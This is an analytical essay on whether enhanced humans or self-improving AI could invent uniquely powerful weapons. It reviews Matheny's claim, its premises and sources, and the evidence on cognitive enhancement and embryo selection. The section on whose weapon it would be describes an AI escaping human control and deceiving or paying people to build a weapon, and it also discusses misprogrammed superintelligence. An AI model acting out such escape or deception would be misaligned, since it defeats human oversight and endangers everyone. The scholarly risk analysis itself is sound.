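# Could smarter minds or self-improving machines invent uniquely powerful weapons? The argument and its assumptions

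## What the argument says

Some writers on human extinction have argued that minds more capable than today's best humans might invent weapons that ordinary people would not. The writers are referring to technologically enhanced human minds and self-improving computers. Matheny (2007) wrote in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, an article in *Risk Analysis*, that such minds "could exceed normal human ingenuity to create uniquely powerful weapons".

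The claim is one clause in the article's list of technologies that were still theoretical in 2007, and Matheny supports it by citing seven earlier works. His worked example is asteroid defence, where he estimates the cost of preventing an impact large enough to cause human extinction. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile, *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, describes him as a health economist who assessed the risks of biological weapons and pandemics, and he reasons in the article as a health economist might. Even a very improbable extinction event may be worth paying to prevent, because it would eliminate all future human lives as well as present ones. By that reasoning, a speculative hazard can belong on the list without being likely, and Matheny claims only that smarter minds or self-improving machines "could" invent such weapons.

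Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković (2008) presented a softer version the next year in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction*, an article for general readers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They suggested that advances in neuroscience and computation might improve cognition in ways that "accelerate the invention of new weapons". The idea again gets one sentence, next to self-replicating nanomachines, among technologies that "remain theoretical but might be developed this century".

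### Never, or only later

The two sentences make different claims. The strong claim is about exceeding normal human ingenuity, which means finding weapons that ordinary people would never find, however long they looked. The weak claim is about accelerating invention, which means finding weapons sooner than people would have found them anyway.

Recent writing contains both claims, sometimes within a few lines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists possible "superweapons" and adds that others are "unknown unknowns" beyond today's foresight. The next paragraph calls superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", which is the weak claim. The remark about unknown unknowns fits either claim, though it sounds like the strong one, because a weapon that nobody could foresee in 2025 might still be one that human laboratories would have reached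 by 2100.

The weak claim is easier to state with numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a "technology explosion" that would fit a century of progress into a decade. In their model, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Ten times as many researchers would not be enough, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

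The danger of developing weapons sooner comes from some technologies speeding up more than others. If every technology arrived the same number of years early, the change might be harmless. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. So the weak claim also needs the assumption that faster thinking would help weapons more than the defences against them.

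The strong claim has a different problem in that nobody can give an example, because any weapon a person can describe is one a person has already thought of. "Never" is also hard to separate from "much later", because a weapon that would take human science a thousand years to develop is out of reach for all practical purposes.

### The terms

Four terms recur in this literature, and writers do not all use them alike.

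Cognitive enhancement means raising human mental ability with drugs, devices, genetic selection or other methods. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define it as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind", and they include education, caffeine, the World Wide Web and even peer-reviewed journals. Matheny's claim is already true under this definition, and not very interesting, since educated people with libraries and calculating machines built the atomic bomb. The claim worth arguing about concerns enhancement that takes people well beyond today's best minds.

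*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects. In many fields they also perform worse than one human brain; for example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion matters here because large organisations, not lone geniuses, produced the most powerful existing weapons. "Normal human ingenuity" therefore has to mean the ingenuity of organised science, and a machine would not exceed that just by outdoing any single physicist.

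In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a more capable successor, which in turn builds a better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in ability that self-improvement might cause. The name comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Self-improvement,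 which by Ord's definition has already begun, can therefore happen without an explosion.

### Three meanings of "uniquely powerful"

Matheny's phrase can mean at least three things.

A weapon may be more destructive than any before it. The largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, for example, released over a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

A weapon may instead be easier to make, and engineered pathogens are the usual example. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the knowledge, equipment and materials for them are more accessible than those for nuclear weapons. A small stock can also do great harm because pathogens copy themselves.

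A weapon may also be powerful because it defeats every defence. Germany's V-2 rocket came down on London in 1944 faster than sound, and the British could not stop one in flight. But it was expensive, carried about as much explosive as a large ordinary bomb, and did not change the outcome of the war. A weapon can be powerful in one sense and weak in the other two. The modern candidates in this group mostly threaten deterrence, the defence that nuclear states rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, and a missile shield good enough to stop an enemy from striking back. Neither would kill anyone by itself, but either would remove the threat of retaliation that now makes a first strike suicidal.

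### The five premises

To get from cleverer minds to a catastrophe, the argument needs five premises.

1. Growth: it is possible to produce minds far more capable than today's best humans.
2. Existence: nature permits weapons much more powerful than those we know.
3. Invention: more capable minds would find such weapons when ordinary people would not, or would find them much sooner.
4. Construction: someone could test and build the designs without delays that thinking cannot remove.
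5. Use: someone would use such a weapon, and defence and deterrence would fail.

The argument fails if any one premise is false, so it can be unlikely to hold even when each premise is fairly likely. Suppose each premise had a four in five chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true would then be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, and they describe a single route. A different kind of weapon would have its own odds.

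People most often take the invention premise for granted, because it can seem true by definition. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than we are. That is true, but the growth premise then has to include the claim that a real machine will meet that demanding a standard, and this still has to be shown. A system might outdo everyone at mathematics and still be a poor judge of which laboratory result to trust. Chan and colleagues allow for such uneven ability, saying that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so generally.

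Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, locates the gap more exactly. He sets the word "intelligence" aside and works with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself: a system with more of it can create a successor with proportionately more again. Programming ability is one of his candidates. H is some capacity that we care about for its own sake, and his examples include the capacity "to create weapons". Growth in G carries H along with it only if G "loosely tracks" H, which Chalmers defines as follows. For every level y there is a level x such that, for every system a of the relevant type,

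if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y.

The growth premise is that G amplifies itself, starting from us. The invention premise is that G tracks H, where H is skill at making weapons. The growth premise can be true while the invention premise is false, and Chalmers treats the link between any two capacities as a substantive question. He thinks skill at science is more likely than happiness to rise with G. Weapon design is presumably closely related to science, which supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

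The same formula shows why a system can invent a powerful weapon only if physics allows such a weapon to exist. Let H stand for the power of the best weapon that a system can design, and suppose that physics sets a ceiling on the power of weapons. Once H reaches that ceiling, no increase in G can raise it. Chalmers's argument requires H to rise far beyond human levels (he uses a hundredfold increase as an illustration), but not for ever, so a ceiling weakens the argument only if it is low.

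His conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters". Defeaters are whatever keeps a system from using a capacity it has: a disaster, a lack of inclination, or active prevention by someone. Chalmers has in mind the capacity to build further intelligent systems, and he is inclined to think defeaters are the most serious obstacles. With weapons, being able to do something is even further from doing it, so the argument needs its premises about construction and use. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains.

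How much weight each premise bears depends on what "uniquely powerful" means.

| Premise | More destructive | Easier to make | Defeats every defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Needed | Needed, though ability well short of superintelligence might do | Needed mainly as a lead over rivals |
| Existence | Needed in full | Hardly needed; a cheap route to a known level of harm is enough | Needed in relative form: no counter exists, or none that would come in time |
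| Invention | Needed | Needed | Needed, and the defenders must fail to find the counter |
| Construction | Needed; large plants and tests are likely | Mostly true by definition | Needed, and before rivals can copy or react |
| Use | Needed; the owners are few and others may deter them | Needed; the possible owners are many, and one is enough | Defence fails by definition, but someone must be willing to attack |

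A loose version of the argument uses the hydrogen bomb as proof that weapons can become far more destructive, and the pathogen as proof that small groups could make them. But the argument needs a single weapon with both properties, and this version never names one. Such a weapon might be possible. In 2008, Sandberg and colleagues thought that engineered pathogens might become capable of causing human extinction, though they considered such an event unlikely at the time.

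The strong and weak claims also depend on different premises. The strong claim requires minds of a better quality than ours, and weapons that nature allows but human science would never reach. The weak claim requires neither. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. None of them would have to be cleverer than the best person alive, so the weak claim could still be true even if the growth premise, as worded above, is false. It depends heavily on construction instead, because if a weapon needs ten years of testing and building, finding the design in a week saves only the time that people would have spent thinking.

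### Whose weapon it is

Matheny's clause also leaves out who would use the weapon. There are three cases, and they differ mostly in the use premise.

If people use a weapon that a machine invented, the machine needs no aims of its own, and the danger comes from the same states and terrorist groups as before, with better weapon designs. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rival states and "rogue actors" as separate threats because fear of retaliation may restrain a government but not a small group. A state could also turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, according to Chan and colleagues, and rivals who expected this might attack first.

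A machine might use a weapon it invented, but more would have to go wrong in this case. The system would have to escape human control, have goals that an attack would serve, and get the weapon built, either by robots or by people it pays or deceives. Deterrence would also be harder to plan. A government can threaten another country's cities, but it is unclear what threat would deter a machine.

Enhanced people might instead use a weapon that they invented themselves. The users would then be the inventors, or at least belong to the same group, and they would have bodies and families that a plague or a nuclear war would harm too. They would also probably have a smaller lead than a machine would. Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion", because living tissue limits the speed of thought and the brain's architecture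 may limit its scope. The most dangerous thing that enhanced people invented might then be a better machine, which leads back to the other two cases.

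## The works behind the claim

When Matheny wrote, few scholars had studied human extinction as a subject of its own. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, complained that there was more scholarly work on the habits of the dung fly. Of the seven works Matheny cites, Bostrom's is a journal article, and *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) is a magazine essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Four are books: *The End of the World* (1996) by the philosopher John Leslie, *Our Final Century* (2003) by the astronomer Martin Rees, *Catastrophe* (2004) by the judge Richard Posner, and *Annihilation from Within* (2006) by Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan. Bostrom and Ćirković edited the seventh, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which came out in 2008, a year after Matheny's article, and includes a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

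The claim is a single clause with seven citations. Leslie, Joy, Bostrom and Iklé each come closer to making part of the claim than all of it. They write about minds that overtake ours and about terrible weapons, but mostly as separate dangers. Whether Rees, Posner or a contributor to the edited volume connects the two has not been checked here.

### The machine that takes over inventing

The idea that a machine could take over inventing is older than all seven works. *Trust and Cooperation*, an article on fears of superintelligent AI, credits Good with proposing the intelligence explosion in 1965 and the computer scientist Vernor Vinge with exploring it in 1993.

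Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He was hopeful about such a machine, and opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. His conclusion about invention is true by definition, as it is for Bostrom's superintelligence, and it applies to weapons only because it applies to inventions of every kind.

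Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* described several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Matheny's pairing of enhanced people with self-improving computers resembles this list, and Bostrom cites the essay among his sources on superintelligence. Vinge also argued that fear would not stop the work, because every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, military as well as economic. He thought a government that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else finished it first.

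This supports the growth premise by explaining why people would keep trying. It relies only on the familiar military value of better automation and doesn't assume that the research will lead to an unheard-of weapon. Joy and Iklé put more weight on commerce and medicine. Joy contrasts nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which government laboratories developed, with newer technologies that companies pursue for profit. In Columbia University Press' *An Interview with Fred Iklé*, Iklé says that computer firms compete to design ever smarter machines, and that governments support brain research to find cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's. If Joy and Iklé are right, the research would continue even if no government wanted a weapon from it.

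### How smarter minds do harm

Bostrom's article is about existential risks, which he defines as risks that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He calls sudden disasters that end intelligent life "bangs" and ranks them roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth and "something unforeseen" seventh. He offers the ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

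To support Matheny's clause, the superintelligence in Bostrom's fourth entry would have to design the nanomachine or the pathogen in the other entries. Bostrom doesn't connect them in this way. In the entry on superintelligence, the machine annihilates humanity because its makers gave it the wrong goals, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". His example is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. Nobody in this example designs a weapon, and the death is a side effect of building the calculator. The machine would need remarkable technology to build it, but Bostrom assumes the machine could get that technology and doesn't explain how.

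He comes closer to Matheny's sentence in the article's discussion of what he calls "shrieks". These are futures in which highly enhanced beings arise but achieve only a very small part of what would have been possible and desirable. One begins with an upload, a human mind that has been transferred from a brain to a computer. People could enhance such a mind by running it faster, giving it more computing power or streamlining its structure. Past a certain point, the upload might begin recursive self-improvement. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly as they were. That upload "could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect nanotechnological designs".

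This upload is both an enhanced human mind and a self-improving computer program, so it combines the two inventors in Matheny's clause, but it invents technology in general. Bostrom imagines it using its power to stop other people from uploading, and he fears this would lead to a world that reflects the preferences of one selfish mind. He does not present this as a route to extinction. He also writes of inventing "rapidly" and perfecting designs, which fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

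Leslie describes more ordinary dangers from computers. *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), an article that appeared shortly before his book, warned that computers controlled nuclear weapons more than the public knew, and that important information systems might break down. It also reported that several AI researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced everybody, and added that the computers might soon be working towards this themselves. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) listed replacement by computers again. His book lists weapons separately, according to *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review that reproduces its catalogue of risks. Nuclear, biological and chemical warfare are among the risks that people already recognise, while nanotechnology and computers are separate entries on another list.

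*Trust and Cooperation* objects to the whole literature on superintelligence. It argues that the real threat is "super-power", because an AI system well below human intelligence could cause a catastrophe if people put it in charge of something destructive enough, such as existing missiles. That danger could be real even if the growth and invention premises were both false.

Joy also worries that machines will replace people, and he cites an account by the roboticist Hans Moravec that involves no weapons. When a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would displace humans in a similar way. They would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until humans could not afford to live.

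Iklé is the only one of the four who connects a superhuman mind directly with military power. He expects brain science and computing to produce a system that joins human minds to the memory and calculating capacity of advanced computers. The Washington Times (2006) quotes his prediction that this advance will "obliterate all previous notions about military power". In *Event Horizon*, a review of the book, Leiken (2007) describes Iklé's scenario, in which American intelligence finds that another scientifically advanced country, perhaps China, has made the breakthrough.

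In the passages of his forecast that Leiken and The Washington Times quote, Iklé does not say what would make the new system so powerful. It might invent weapons. It might also plan campaigns, break codes or run a war economy better than any government could, and any of these could change the balance of power without new weapons. Iklé seems to think this vagueness is unavoidable. He compares people trying to imagine the political order of that world to chimpanzees trying to understand what goes on in a nearby village. If the comparison is right, it is also a reason to doubt any confident prediction about the weapons.

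The catastrophe in Iklé's title doesn't require a new weapon either. An aspiring dictator sets off a couple of nuclear bombs in his own country and seizes power in the panic. Iklé did not expect the superhuman system before the end of the 21st century. Leiken thought this too cautious, and pointed to the regular doubling of transistors on a chip and the invention of a chip that interfaces with the brain. These advances showed that the parts were improving, but not that anyone knew how to combine them into a superior mind.

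### Where the weapons come from

The weapons part of the claim comes from Joy, who argues that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics will bring destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, because "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". He calls this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by contrast, required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and chemical and biological programmes tended to need large-scale activities. The harm from the newer technologies could be vast because their products, unlike a bomb, copy themselves.

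Joy's argument concerns knowledge that spreads freely once it exists, and the person who uses it may be no cleverer than other specialists. One of his examples is Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases an engineered disease after his family is murdered. Joy also remarks that we are lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski would have been more dangerous with different training, even if he were no smarter. These are weapons in the "easier to make" sense, and Joy's fear would be just as reasonable if nobody ever became smarter than today's best scientists.

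The danger that Bostrom ranks first is similar. Mature nanotechnology, he writes, would make it possible to build robots the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter, copy themselves and destroy the living world. Making them would require neither rare isotopes nor large, easily identifiable industrial plants. Later in the article he imagines that a leading laboratory has just developed the first general assembler, a device that builds structures with atomic precision. Plans for dangerous replicators, worked out in advance, may already be on the internet. In this scenario the weapon is designed before anyone has a machine that can build it, which is nearly the reverse of Matheny's picture, where the missing element is a mind clever enough to think of the weapon.

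Joy and Bostrom both took the idea of replicators from Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. Leslie had earlier guessed that a "grey goo" disaster, in which self-replicating machines multiply out of control, was probably two or three centuries away.

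Bostrom's discussion of arms races relies on a source that does treat AI and weapons together, Mark Gubrud's conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud expects advanced AI and nanotechnology to expose older arsenals, including nuclear weapons, to new forms of attack. But he is dismissive of superweapon fantasies, which he thinks usually assume that the enemy will not adapt or catch up. He argues that clever gadgets are irrelevant against an equal opponent who can simply blow you up.

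Gubrud focuses more on production. Factories that copy themselves would let a country repeatedly double its forces at very low cost, and he thinks fully automated military production would destabilise a confrontation between equals in the same way. Each side would feel pressure to start its build-up first. AI matters here because it can run the factories, even if it never produces an original idea about weapons.

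### What the sources argue for and what they assume

Matheny's sentence combines the inventor from Good, Vinge and Bostrom's upload, the military stakes from Iklé, and the catastrophic weapon from Joy and other parts of Bostrom's list. The combination is reasonable enough, since a mind that could perfect nanotechnology could presumably perfect the dangerous kind, but Leslie, Joy, Bostrom and Iklé had not made it in this form. Later writers often treat these ideas separately. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe: people use AI to wage more powerful wars, AI speeds up other sciences faster than governments can respond, or people lose control of a highly capable system. Matheny's clause combines the first two and allows for the third.

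The growth premise is the most fully argued. Good describes the feedback loop, Vinge explains why people would pursue it, and Bostrom reasons that a mind in software would be much easier to improve than one in a biological brain, but none of them shows how far the improvement would go.

The sources support the existence premise with one detailed candidate, the replicator, and a general expectation of surprises. Bostrom lists "something unforeseen" because it would be foolish to think we have anticipated every serious risk, and Leslie had already ended his list of man-made disasters with "Something-we-know-not-what". In his entry on physics disasters, Bostrom adds that scientists discover strange phenomena all the time, so real dangers may exist even if every one we have imagined is impossible. This is a good reason for caution about experiments, but it is weaker evidence for weapons, because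 people must be able to build and control a weapon and must choose to use it.

Joy quotes one direct prediction, from the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke suspected that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce "weapons so terrible" that missiles would seem primitive. He called his crystal ball "often cloudy", and in the quoted passage he does not explain how the technology would produce such weapons.

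The invention premise gets the least support, although it is central to Matheny's sentence. Bostrom gives it a single sentence in the passage on uploads. Humans had already thought of the weapons that he and Joy describe most fully. Even Bostrom's example of a surprise in biology did not require an unusual mind. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations accidentally produced a deadlier mouse virus. Joy's history of the atomic bomb supports Matheny more, since Joy credits the bomb's quick invention to "an incredible collection of great minds". But these were human minds backed by a large national project.

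Joy and Bostrom argue for the construction premise, though mainly for weapons that don't need large industrial facilities. Joy adds that the final step in proving a new technology may not be as large and difficult as it was for the atomic bomb, so a breakthrough in self-copying machines could come suddenly. Neither explains how a superhuman mind would get its own inventions built.

The case that such weapons would be used is much stronger for human attackers than for machines. Joy's argument requires only a few extreme individuals. Bostrom thinks a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, and he cites Gubrud's argument that rival states would have strong incentives to arm quickly and, in a crisis, to strike first. When the attacker is a machine, Bostrom's argument depends on a programming mistake, and he says only that we "might" make one.

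The overall estimates of extinction risk do not fill these gaps. Leslie first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 per cent because of the "doomsday argument". According to this argument, people alive today would be extraordinarily early humans if the human race lasted for millions of years, but would have a fairly ordinary place in history if it ended soon, so we should take an early end more seriously. The argument does not depend on what causes the extinction. Bostrom thought it a mistake to apply it to our actual situation, and put the chance of an existential disaster at no less than 25 per cent on other grounds. His figure is a subjective judgement about all hazards combined, and he gives no separate figure for inventive machines.

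Bostrom also warns that films and novels may make exciting disasters seem more probable than dull ones. This bias could easily make the threat of a genius with a superweapon seem more likely than it is, and Joy cites a thriller and *Star Trek* to support his fears.

Bostrom thought that faster invention would, on balance, make the world safer. He argued that a superintelligence would speed up all of nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and a working defence. He also saw a strong case for enhancing human intelligence "as vigorously as possible". These views were in keeping with the early field, whose first wave Beard and Torres describe in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* as explicitly transhumanist, meaning that its members wanted people to use technology to exceed their biological limits. In a footnote to his article, Bostrom observes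 that hammers can crush skulls, and concedes that enhancement could make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions.

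## How far human intelligence could be raised

For people, the growth premise means that drugs, devices or genetics could produce minds far more capable than the best alive today. Researchers mostly measure such gains in IQ points. IQ tests rank people against others of their age. The average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so about two people in three score between 85 and 115. The argument about weapons depends on people's skill at invention, which IQ measures only partly, but scores are still somewhat informative even near the top. *SRG 4*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, cites research in which test performance predicted differences in careers among students in the top 1 per cent for quantitative ability.

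### Drugs, currents and implants

Stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers that affect attention and motivation. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses in healthy adults. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, by 0.12. Dexamphetamine had no reliable effect. On the IQ scale these gains would equal about 3 and 2 points, though the trials tested memory and attention more than general intelligence. The benefit presumably fades as the drug wears off.

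The drugs may not help at all with harder problems. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave volunteers a puzzle about packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and made more moves than on a placebo, but the items they packed were worth slightly less. Bostrom expected little from drugs of this kind, and they remain mainly treatments for attention disorders and sleepiness.

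Brain stimulation usually means passing a weak current through the scalp, which makes neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. In 2015 Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions and found no reliable effect on the thinking of healthy adults. Combining several sessions with training looks somewhat more effective. In 2025 Roi Cohen Kadosh's group reported that stimulation helped some young adults learn calculation, mainly those with weaker connections between the relevant brain regions. That is useful for people who struggle, but gives little reason to think stimulation would make the best mathematicians better.

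A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, through electrodes. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks such implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence, though enthusiasts imagine them providing perfect recall and fast arithmetic. Surgery is risky, and eyes and ears already bring in information at a rate that is hard to beat. Even with a faster connection, people would probably still be limited by how fast they can think. He also rejects the idea of copying knowledge directly between brains, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. The devices that companies such as Neuralink were implanting in 2025 let paralysed people control a computer, but nobody has shown that they make healthy people better at reasoning.

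### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is easier to quantify. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually has several embryos. A clinic takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA and computes a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

Testing embryos for a single-gene disease is much simpler than testing them for intelligence. Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that people with a specific mutation in the HBB gene develop sickle cell anaemia. Known common variants each shift intelligence by only a tiny amount, and most of them cancel out.

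Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, modelled what selection might achieve once the scores became good. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best of ten embryos gains about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). The table compares their figures with those in *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates of genetic enhancement who used a more cautious estimate of what scores can predict.

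| Embryos to choose from | Average gain, Shulman and Bostrom | Average gain, *How to Make Superbabies* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | about 2 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | about 6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 10.5 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | not given |

The values in both columns level off quickly as the number of embryos increases. The hundredth embryo has only a one in a hundred chance of being the best so far, and when it is, it is usually only slightly better than the previous best. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection by itself to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

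The gain from a real polygenic score depends on R², the share of the differences between people that the score explains. Brothers and sisters vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people do (measured by variance), which gives the approximation

gain ≈ i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2),

where i(n) is the average height of the best of n draws, 1.54 for ten embryos. Because of the square root, a score that explains four times as much only doubles the gain. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that common variants could explain about 33 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores. The formula then gives roughly 9 points for the best of ten, which Branwen treats as a ceiling for this kind of score. The best score available in 2016 would have gained about 3.

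Those figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Many embryos do not, because they fail to survive freezing, fail to implant or are miscarried. When Branwen put the losses from two real groups of IVF patients into the model, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Results would vary widely, so parents could easily pick an embryo that turned out below its siblings. The researchers also tested the method on large families with grown children, using height, which is easier to predict than IQ. The child with the highest predicted height was actually the tallest in only 7 of 28 families, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for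 ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. That is probably still better than guessing in families of that size.

Scores also tend to work worse within families than between them. A variant may be more common in richer or better educated families, and the score then partly predicts the home a child grows up in. Embryos from one couple would share that home, so this part of the prediction is useless for choosing among them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, accounts for this but assumes an optimal predictor. It estimates a gain of 6 points from choosing among ten embryos, the same figure advocates give. The two sides disagree more about whether that gain is worth having than about the calculation.

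Nicholas Katsanis, a geneticist who praised the 2019 study, told Science News he worried that it might encourage clinics to sell IQ screening. Companies now sell such screening. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that Nucleus Genomics offers intelligence predictions along with tests for some 2,000 hereditary diseases. The company's model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

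That number appears to be the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. If so, the best embryo would beat the average one by about 7 points, which is not far above 6, so the claim is optimistic but not wildly so. The average is the fair comparison because it is what parents would get without choosing. Professional organisations still call the marketing premature and reckless, Porneso reports, and scientists are divided. The first child from this kind of selection was born in 2020, so nobody has yet compared a selected adult's IQ with the prediction.

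### Beyond one round of selection

A gain of six IQ points would not make anyone cleverer than the cleverest people alive. Embryo selection would have to be repeated over generations to do that. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each generation would add less than 65 points after five generations and less than 130 after ten. If each generation had to grow up before having children, ten generations would take about 250 years.

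*Iterated embryo selection* describes a way to avoid the wait. Shulman first proposed the method in its current form in 2009. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. It would combine these to make new embryos and choose again. Only embryos from the last round would become children. Branwen thinks about a dozen rounds might fit into roughly a year if every step worked. According to *SRG 4*, genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

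Nobody can yet do the middle step reliably in humans. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human egg cells from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection* gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells, but not the date the forecast was made. In the surveys it cites, only 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, though Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born.

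Gene editing would change DNA directly, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts the genome at a chosen place. Parents could give a child variants that neither of them carries. Polygenic scores identify variants that correlate with higher intelligence, but the cause is often a neighbouring variant, and editing the wrong one achieves nothing. Each edit also raises intelligence very little and risks damage elsewhere in the genome. Branwen wrote that the technique could not yet make more than a few different edits at once.

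No one has measured an effect of gene editing on human intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, in whom he had altered a gene connected with HIV infection. American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to edit embryos to prevent disease. D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that the consequences of embryo editing for the human species are still unclear.

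The most ambitious estimate of what genetics allows comes from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who argues in Nautilus' *Super intelligent humans are coming* that a genome with every favourable variant might correspond to an IQ above 1,000. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a small effect, so a genome can be pictured as 10,000 coin tosses in which each head adds a little intelligence. People average 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 5,000 heads, or 100 standard deviations, above average.

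*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) replies that nobody knows what such a number means. That seems right, because an IQ score is a rank, and six standard deviations above average is already about one person in a billion. Hsu's calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. In his favour, breeders have pushed crops and farm animals well beyond their ancestors, but fast-growing chickens also have bad legs and weak hearts. The coin model does show that ordinary people are nowhere near a genetic maximum. To gain one standard deviation, though, a gene editor would have to turn 50 tails into heads, or more if upbringing and chance account for part of the differences between people.

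### More exceptional people

A modest rise in average intelligence can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. Suppose that test scores follow a normal curve and that a treatment raises everyone's IQ by one standard deviation, or 15 points. Before the treatment, about 0.003 per cent of people score above 160, which is four standard deviations above the average. Afterwards, 160 is only three standard deviations above the new average, and 0.135 per cent of people exceed it, about 43 times as many. In a population of eight billion, the number rises from roughly 250,000 to 10.8 million. Even the 2.5-point gain that Karavani and colleagues estimated would double the number of people above 160.

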